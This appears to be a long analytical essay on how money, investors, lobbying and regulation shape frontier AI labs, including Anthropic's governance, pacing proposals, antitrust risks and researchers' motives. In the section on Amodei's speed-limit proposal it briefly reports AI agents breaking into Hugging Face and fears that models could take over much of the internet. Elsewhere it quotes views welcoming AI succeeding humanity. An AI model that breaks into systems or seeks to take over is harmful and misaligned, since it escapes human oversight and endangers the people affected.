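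Amodei told TIME that after OpenAI's crisis he felt Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", and that its checks made a similar crisis much harder to imagine. But four directors chosen by the trust could still dismiss a chief executive, and staff could threaten to leave. Toner and McCauley instead concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that society must not leave the spread of AI to private companies alone.

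### Investors who don't vote

Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. These shares carry no general voting rights, and neither do the larger stakes held by Amazon (14.6% of the company) and Google (13.4%).

An investor without a vote can still attach conditions to its funding. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic held back a model for three months and missed such a target, it could lose money it was counting on, even though Google had no vote on the delay. The directors would know this when deciding whether to hold the model back.

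Lenders have similar influence. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. The loans carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. A $10 billion loan would grow to $15.4 billion in five years if Anthropic added all the interest to the debt. Anthropic could put off interest payments in a slow year, but would need even more revenue later.

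Zinner cautions that none of this shows a supplier has used its rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Such pressure would be hard to detect from outside, because a company that wants the money will try to meet the conditions before anyone complains.

### "Only investors could pay for this"

The labs' main reply to critics is that a mission is useless without the money to pursue it. OpenAI's spending supports this argument. It spent $34 billion in 2025, and at that rate the $38 million Musk gave it would have lasted about ten hours. Lévesque accepts that AI takes so much capital that labs have to keep raising funds, and thinks this is why labs with such different structures behave the same way.

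The reply holds only if the mission requires building the most advanced models. A nonprofit could have tested other companies' models or done safety research for far less money. The founders believed they had to build the most advanced models themselves to influence how AGI turned out, and once they chose to do so, they needed investors.

The reply also doesn't explain what investors must get in return. Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion by selling shares to buyers who will have almost no say over the company. Investors will evidently pay for shares without effective votes as long as the possible profits are large. OpenAI's restructuring fits this pattern, because the nonprofit kept control and investors got rid of the cap on their returns. Investors seem to care much more about limits on their returns than about who chooses the directors.

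Even so, OpenAI may not have needed to abolish the cap to raise new money. Someone who buys shares at a valuation of $1 trillion would lose little from a cap at ten times the purchase price, because the cap would apply only if OpenAI became worth more than $10 trillion. Early investors and employees had more to gain from removing the cap, and they had already supplied their money and work. OpenAI's best argument for removing it is probably that buyers on a stock exchange expect every share of the same class to be worth the same, which is difficult if each group of investors has its own cap.

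Lévesque's conclusion that the labs resolve *any* tension in favour of financial interest is too strong. Anthropic risked government contracts over limits on military use, and OpenAI delayed its most important training run in August 2026. But these decisions cost the companies little compared with their revenue or value, and OpenAI's investors got nearly everything they wanted on the larger question of who receives the profits from AGI.

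### Wealth or control?

The desire for wealth and the desire for control often go together, but they can sometimes be told apart. In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed fairly easily that a company should make profits, but quarrelled over who would run it. Musk, already a billionaire, stopped funding OpenAI when he couldn't have control. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, yet he fought to return when the board fired him six months later.

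Anthropic's founders have separated control from ownership most clearly. Each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the November price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Together they own about 9% of the company but have 50.1% of the general votes, and they can keep those votes even after giving away nearly all their shares. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so giving shares away doesn't necessarily mean giving up the votes attached to them.

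The evidence that founders want control is clearer than the evidence that they want wealth, though Brockman's diary shows that some wanted both, and founders may not keep their pledges. A founder may also want control to protect the mission from people who care less about it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to shield Anthropic's leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. Documents about voting rights can't show whether founders want that freedom so they can be more careful or so they can do as they like.

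Amazon and Google hold over a quarter of Anthropic without voting rights, and thousands of other investors have bought shares whose votes can't outweigh the founders'. These investors are betting that people they can't remove will make them richer. If Anthropic's founders one day choose not to delay a dangerous model, it may be because they are short of money or fear a rival, but it won't be because shareholders outvoted them.

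## How companies' money and advice shape regulation

A government could forbid a lab to release a dangerous model even if the lab's founders, staff and investors all wanted to release it. Critics argue that companies use their money to prevent such restrictions. The United States has few laws on frontier AI, but it also had few before the labs were rich, so the small number of laws doesn't by itself show that companies' money has prevented regulation.

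### The rules in December 2026

No American federal law requires a company to show that an AI model is safe before releasing it. Instead, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) in September 2026. The companies made four promises, mainly about internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

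The companies have since agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team monitoring safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company would not break the law by missing any of these dates.

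State and European laws are binding but mostly require documentation and reporting. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. None of these laws limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

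The federal government has nevertheless stopped a lab from selling its best products. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system, even though an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

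Frontier labs have few written rules to follow, but officials can still intervene when they choose. A profit-seeking company can hire engineers to meet a published safety standard, but if approval depends on officials' judgement, it also has a reason to spend money on winning their goodwill.

### Lobbyists and super PACs

Lobbying is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In 2025, it spent an average of $1.76 million overall every half-hour. Anthropic reported spending $720,000 on lobbying in 2024, up from $280,000 the year before. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but much of that had nothing to do with AI.

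The industry's donors have spent more on elections. They give mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of these committees dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

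The AI industry took its approach to election spending from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a crypto super PAC raised a large fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and support friendly ones in both parties. Spending heavily to defeat a few candidates can warn hundreds of other politicians against favouring regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

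Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who had co-written the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future disliked. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was no less inclined to regulate.

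Some company money supported stronger regulation. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) divides $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs into $27.9 million from groups that oppose most regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more of it. The larger figure includes spending by committees hostile to the whole industry, so only part of it represents Anthropic's side.

### What did the election money buy?

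In the November election, crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. Even before the election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

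These results are a poor measure of the committees' influence, though. Donors who want to change an outcome spend most where it is in doubt, so a committee can lose many races and still have made each one closer. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how Democrats won control of Congress, and such a national swing would have defeated many of the Republicans the committees supported, however much the committees spent. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and says it is unclear how much AI affected the results.

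Victories can also overstate how much the spending affected elections. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. That money may still buy access, since a new member of Congress is likely to return a donor's call.

The effect of a threat is even harder to observe, because it consists of bills that legislators don't introduce. Researchers could measure it by comparing how often legislators proposed AI rules before and after Leading the Future began spending, in states where it was and wasn't active. Without such a comparison, the evidence shows that companies and their investors tried to influence AI law through elections, but not that they succeeded.

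### The California bill

Two California bills show in more detail how companies affect the text of a law. SB 1047, from 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

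OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic instead asked the state to drop a proposed new agency and remove most of the bill's powers to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. The bill's author accepted much of this, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, not whether people used them for anything risky.

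Anthropic's letter is the clearest example of influence here, because the amendments closely followed it. The letter cost far less than an election campaign. Legislators rarely know how to test an AI model, so they have to ask people who do, many of whom work for the labs. A lab's advice can both improve a law and protect the lab's profits.

The veto is less clear evidence of the companies' influence. Newsom did what the largest companies wanted, but several Democratic members of Congress and some academics had also urged him to block the bill, and Musk, who owned an AI company, had supported it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the duty to publish safety plans but dropped the provisions most likely to cost companies money: the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes.

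A politician may also protect an industry without being lobbied, because the economy depends on it. California collects a lot of tax from technology companies and their employees. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that AI has driven much of America's recent growth and that Trump has made deals tying the economy more closely to the industry's success. This influence also comes from profit, but it wouldn't appear in records of lobbying or donations, and limits on campaign spending wouldn't remove it.

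Companies have had less success with their campaign to override state AI laws. They argue, fairly, that fifty different sets of state rules would be expensive and confusing for any national business. Leading the Future wants a weak federal law to replace them, but a strict one would solve that problem just as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A White House framework released in 2026 would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but it was still a proposal in July 2026.

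### Amodei asks for a speed limit

Anthropic's support for regulation grew more ambitious in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must slow the rate at which their models become more capable, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of models could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

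Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that somebody can verify what it says about safety. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
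3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping restrictions on chip exports.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned his plan to pace AI development into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside the labs, and set rules on the overall pace. It would also limit how fast AI improves AI by making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Amodei doesn't want a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

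Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If that model would raise sales by 10%, the delay costs nearly $800 million in revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to impose, as one would expect from a company whose rivals haven't slowed down.

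Amodei also thinks that a lab can raise standards without a law. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become more interested in the practices. He calls this a race to the top. It could plausibly spread practices that researchers care about and that don't cost much, but it seems unlikely to produce a three-month delay.

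### Why a company might want to be regulated

One reason a profit-seeking lab could want a speed limit is that a common rule would let it slow down without falling behind, as in the models of racing. Altman was already saying in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The less attractive reason is that a rule can hurt rivals more than the company asking for it. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. If the start-up closes and the customers who move to Anthropic bring it $50 million in extra profit, the rule costs Anthropic nothing overall, even if the audits never find a problem. This is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the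 companies they were meant to restrain.

A speed limit on AI development could protect the leading lab or help its rivals, depending on how legislators write it. Suppose the leading lab takes six months to build each generation of models, and a rival six months behind has found a way to do it in four. With no rule, the rival catches up after 18 months. If only a lab that sets a new record has to wait three months before starting its next generation, the rival overtakes the leader after 14 months. If both labs must wait three months after every generation, catching up takes 27 months, so this rule protects the leader and is the only one of the two that deserves to be called regulatory capture.

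### Capture, publicity or alarm?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead, as Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Many American businesses use cheap open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. China probably wouldn't join a voluntary slowdown, so an attempt to control AI could end with restrictions on those models, which would force the businesses to buy from American labs instead.

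Amodei lends this reading some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he could just as naturally have used that phrase to persuade competitors to join. Sacks and Gurley also have allies with money at stake, since the rules the two oppose would hurt companies that build on open models.

Other critics think the warnings are publicity. A company preparing to sell shares might want the public to believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. ABC News reported that the labs' warnings came just when they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms such as the use of AI in war. This criticism fits some of the labs' statements better than Amodei's September essay, which discussed recent break-ins,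 including Anthropic's own.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast the whole industry should move, whether or not Amodei is sincere. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection, because Congress would make the decision, but it leaves open who would advise Congress. Olson reports that critics already distrust METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

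The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for his business. In his 1983 theory of regulation, the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors' shops. Amodei could have both moral and commercial motives.

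### Scott Alexander's reply to the cynics

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives three arguments against the idea that labs warn of catastrophe to help their business. His arguments are much stronger against some versions of the idea than others, though he considers the matter clear.

He first argues that experts without a stake in the big labs are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field who had never worked for a major AI company, turned to activism the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Surveys of academic researchers show similar concern. This is strong evidence that the labs didn't invent the danger. But a company can still exploit a fear that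 other people hold honestly, as the bootleggers did with the Baptists' objection to drink.

Alexander also shows that the labs' leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped organisations building AI could cooperate. This was years before he founded Anthropic, so it is very unlikely that he made up his concern for commercial reasons, but his interests may still have affected which rules he now prefers.

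The argument also fits some leaders better than others. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs in 2017 to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman is one of the main donors to the network that opposes strict regulation. Leaders of the same lab can disagree about AI risk, which a claim about "the companies" leaves out.

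Alexander's remaining argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. The suggestion of a slowdown in September caused global markets to dip. Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" to help China, so asking his administration for strict rules was a poor way to seek favours from it.

But the warnings have not obviously hurt Anthropic. When Amodei published his November essay and revealed the training delay, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, adding roughly $130 billion to its value. The journalist Alex Heath had expected investors to react strongly if a listed lab paused, but presumably he didn't expect the shares to rise. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was short. Companies also sometimes pursue bad plans, so the fact that a plan is bad doesn't prove that nobody tried it. Leading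 the Future, for example, has spent most of its $100 million on a strategy that Altman judged a failure.

Alexander's evidence makes sincere alarm the best explanation for why Amodei began to warn about AI. It is much less useful for showing whether a particular proposal would favour Anthropic. To judge that, a legislator would do better to ignore motives and check which companies the rule would slow down, as in the example of the two labs.

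### When slowing down together is illegal

If the AI labs all wanted to slow down, a contract between them to do so, without action by Congress, could violate US antitrust (competition) law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal without considering its benefits. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

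Safety is not a reliable excuse for restricting competition. In 1978 an American engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said that kind of argument should be made to Congress.

Less drastic cooperation is legally safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms such as joint testing, warning each other about accidents, and sharing compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, but that comes much closer to a restriction on output. Felstead argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating,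 and the federal guidelines that explained how competitors could collaborate lapsed in 2024.

The labs soon had a reason for that fear. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four paying users of the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. The companies may reply that an essay and some approving posts are not an agreement, but the suit shows how awkward it is for a lab to tell rivals that it will slow down if they do. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already said almost exactly that about a pause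 it could verify.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. Another article in Lawfare suggests modeling it on the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would need narrow limits, because labs could use a general permission to coordinate in the name of safety as cover for agreeing to stop cutting prices.

Petitioning the government, by contrast, is legal. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court adopted in 1961, competitors may jointly ask for a law even if their aim is to harm other companies. A lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down therefore has to hire lobbyists, support friendly candidates and ask Congress to restrict its competitors, just as a lab seeking regulatory capture would.

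## What researchers and founders want

Amodei feared AI long before he owned shares in an AI company, and many others who build it seem to want something besides money. Their motives are hard to separate from profit, because somebody who hopes to make discoveries or save the world with AI needs investors as much as somebody who hopes to get rich. But each motive should lead people to do some things that profit wouldn't:

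| Motive | Conduct that profit alone doesn't predict |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | Working for years on problems nobody will pay for |
| Standing among peers | Publishing results that competitors can use |
| Belief in a mission | Refusing higher pay, or giving up shares to leave a company that has abandoned the mission |
| Conviction that it is safer to lead than to follow | Slowing down once safely ahead |

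### Curiosity

At a conference in London in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked for Google, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records Hinton's reply that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, had said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they build it first and argue about what to do with it later.

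Hinton's career fits the remark. He worked on neural networks for decades while computers were too weak to make them useful. In 2012 he auctioned a tiny company he had formed with two students. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), he stopped the bidding at $44 million, although the price might have gone higher, because he wanted to work at Google. He still made a lot of money, but a seller interested only in money would have let the bidding continue.

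The remark is weaker evidence about today's researchers than it seems, because Hinton also told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI before 2070. It is easier to give in to curiosity when the danger is half a century away. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

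Curiosity explains the origin of the ideas better than the scale of the industry. Hinton didn't need the prospect of profit to start his research, but he couldn't have bought a data centre. Neural networks began to work well around 2010, when large data sets and cheap video-game processors became available, and companies then competed to hire the few people who understood them. Bostrom pointed out that a 1% improvement in the program that recommends books on Amazon is worth a lot of money, which pays for the search for the next improvement.

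### Standing among peers

Scientists earn their reputations by publishing. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Publishing the design turned out to help Google's rivals greatly, but nobody knew in 2017 how valuable it would be, so Google may not have thought it was giving up much.

Companies can also profit from their researchers' wish to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compared job offers that different employers had made to the same biologists, and found that employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less. If that held for an AI researcher who would otherwise cost $1 million a year, allowing publication would save the company about $250,000, and would make sense as long as the papers helped competitors by less than that.

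On this account, labs should publish less as their secrets become more valuable, and they have published less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's design, citing competition as well as safety. Researchers probably wanted recognition as much as ever, but letting them publish now meant giving away more valuable secrets.

### Belief in a mission, and fear of who else might lead

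Demis Hassabis told the same London conference that DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to "solve everything else", including disease and poverty. When Google bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars, DeepMind insisted that nobody use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee its research as it came closer to achieving AI. These conditions could only make DeepMind less valuable to a buyer, so they are reasonable evidence that its founders cared about more than the price.

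Altman's early statements are more mixed. In early 2015, while he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes him as saying, in the months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In May 2015, he told Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop AI and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

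The belief in that email, that it is safer to lead than to follow, has since led people to found one lab after another. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which promised to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Each group could sincerely think itself more careful than the last, but each also added a competitor, and in most models of racing, more competitors mean less care. These founders would still have had a reason to race without the profit motive.

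Founders still needed investors' money to act on their convictions. Investors valued Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. If investors hadn't expected a return, Sutskever's conviction might have produced only a small institute and some papers.

Until it is well ahead, a lab that wants to lead for the sake of safety will act almost exactly like one that wants to lead for profit. Both need the best researchers, a great deal of compute, and quick releases to pay for them. The difference should appear once a lab has a comfortable lead, because a lab that wanted the lead for safety would then slow down. The top labs are close together at present, so none has been in that position.

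A few influential people seem willing to let AI succeed humanity, a view that is even harder to reconcile with profit. According to Obsolete, Google's co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from it "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked at DeepMind, said in 2023 that AI could displace people and that "we should not resist succession". In a 2015 talk, he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

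An owner who cares only about wealth has some reason to fear extinction, because the owner would die too and lose any returns. Someone who would welcome AI successors to humanity has less reason to fear it. Under the stag-hunt essay's formula, someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should refuse to build AGI alone once the risk of disaster passes 10%. Someone who thinks it would be only a ninth as bad should go ahead until the risk reaches 90%.

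Page matters more than Sutton here because he and Sergey Brin control Alphabet's votes. But the reports of Page's views are second-hand, and nobody has shown that those views have affected any decision at Google. Sutton was asking a philosophical question, not saying that he would run the risk.

### Refusing money, and leaving

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. He also said they thought OpenAI might become the more valuable company, so a researcher with a large block of OpenAI shares could have turned down $100 million purely out of self-interest rather than devotion to a mission. Within weeks, several well-known OpenAI researchers did join Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who is now Meta AI's chief scientist.

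Resignations over safety are better evidence because they usually cost money. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI, although the company later dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' shares. Alexander notes that Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit that works on alignment, a problem with few paying customers. To do that, he gave up a job at a company that was about to become enormously valuable.

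The most widely noticed departure was Jacob Coxon's in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic two months before it sold shares to the public, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. He warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

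Coxon also rejected the idea that labs talk about extinction to sell their products. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said executives and senior researchers sound more frightened in private than in the press. This is one former employee's account, but if the fear were put on for customers, one would expect them to sound more frightened in public.

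Share sales make it easier for employees to act on principle. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Somebody with $10 million in the bank can more easily afford to resign, or to annoy an employer, than somebody whose wealth is all in shares that can't yet be sold. Plenty of people who could afford to leave have stayed. They may like the work or the money, or think they can do more good from inside, but the fact that they stayed doesn't show which.

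### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such work.

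The first count was above 1,100 signatures. The total had passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 in early August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, who owns Anthropic shares worth billions of dollars.

Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking the government to help slow down the industry that is making them rich, which most people wouldn't do. But signing required little sacrifice. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later and didn't ask any company to slow down now. Their employers weren't likely to punish them, since OpenAI publicly endorsed the aim, as Mowshowitz shows in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The labs also employ many thousands of people who didn't sign.

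The letter shows more clearly the gap between what researchers want and what they have an incentive to do, since the people who wrote and signed it went back to work on the next model. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that going slower would buy much-needed time, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

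Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI made a more expensive request in another letter, urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, so the employees were asking them to turn down business that was on offer.

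### What AI researchers say in surveys

Lab employees are a small part of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey of the rest, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% gave at least 10%. When respondents were asked more directly about extinction or a similar permanent loss of power, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

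In one survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a newer survey, from 2024. Alexander reports that 72% of its respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, and that most of them were academics with no company affiliation.

These results suggest that the market supplies less safety research than people who know the field would choose. Researchers were divided, though, on how fast AI should progress. When asked in 2023 which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Support for faster progress was common among people who didn't own much of an AI company, so the results don't suggest that researchers as a group want to slow down and shareholders are stopping them.

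Opinion may have changed since the earlier survey. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Critics object to asking for probabilities of extinction at all. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of Grace's surveys, complained to Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged speculation without specifying how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about extinction, and that at least one survey should include the question.

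*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. It used a more open question, asking what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and about a fifth named malicious or mistaken use. Most of the researchers (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

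The two sets of answers are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, so its results may not represent the whole field.

### How money changes research without changing minds

Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split between those who want to make AI more capable and those who want to make it safer. Companies hire 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and give each of them 20 times the compute that a university researcher has. Counting a university researcher's compute as one unit, the capability researchers have 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 units and the safety researchers have 10 × 20 + 40 = 240. Researchers are still evenly split, but 77% of the compute goes to capability. If companies also give their safety researchers half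 as much compute as their capability researchers, the figure rises to 85%.

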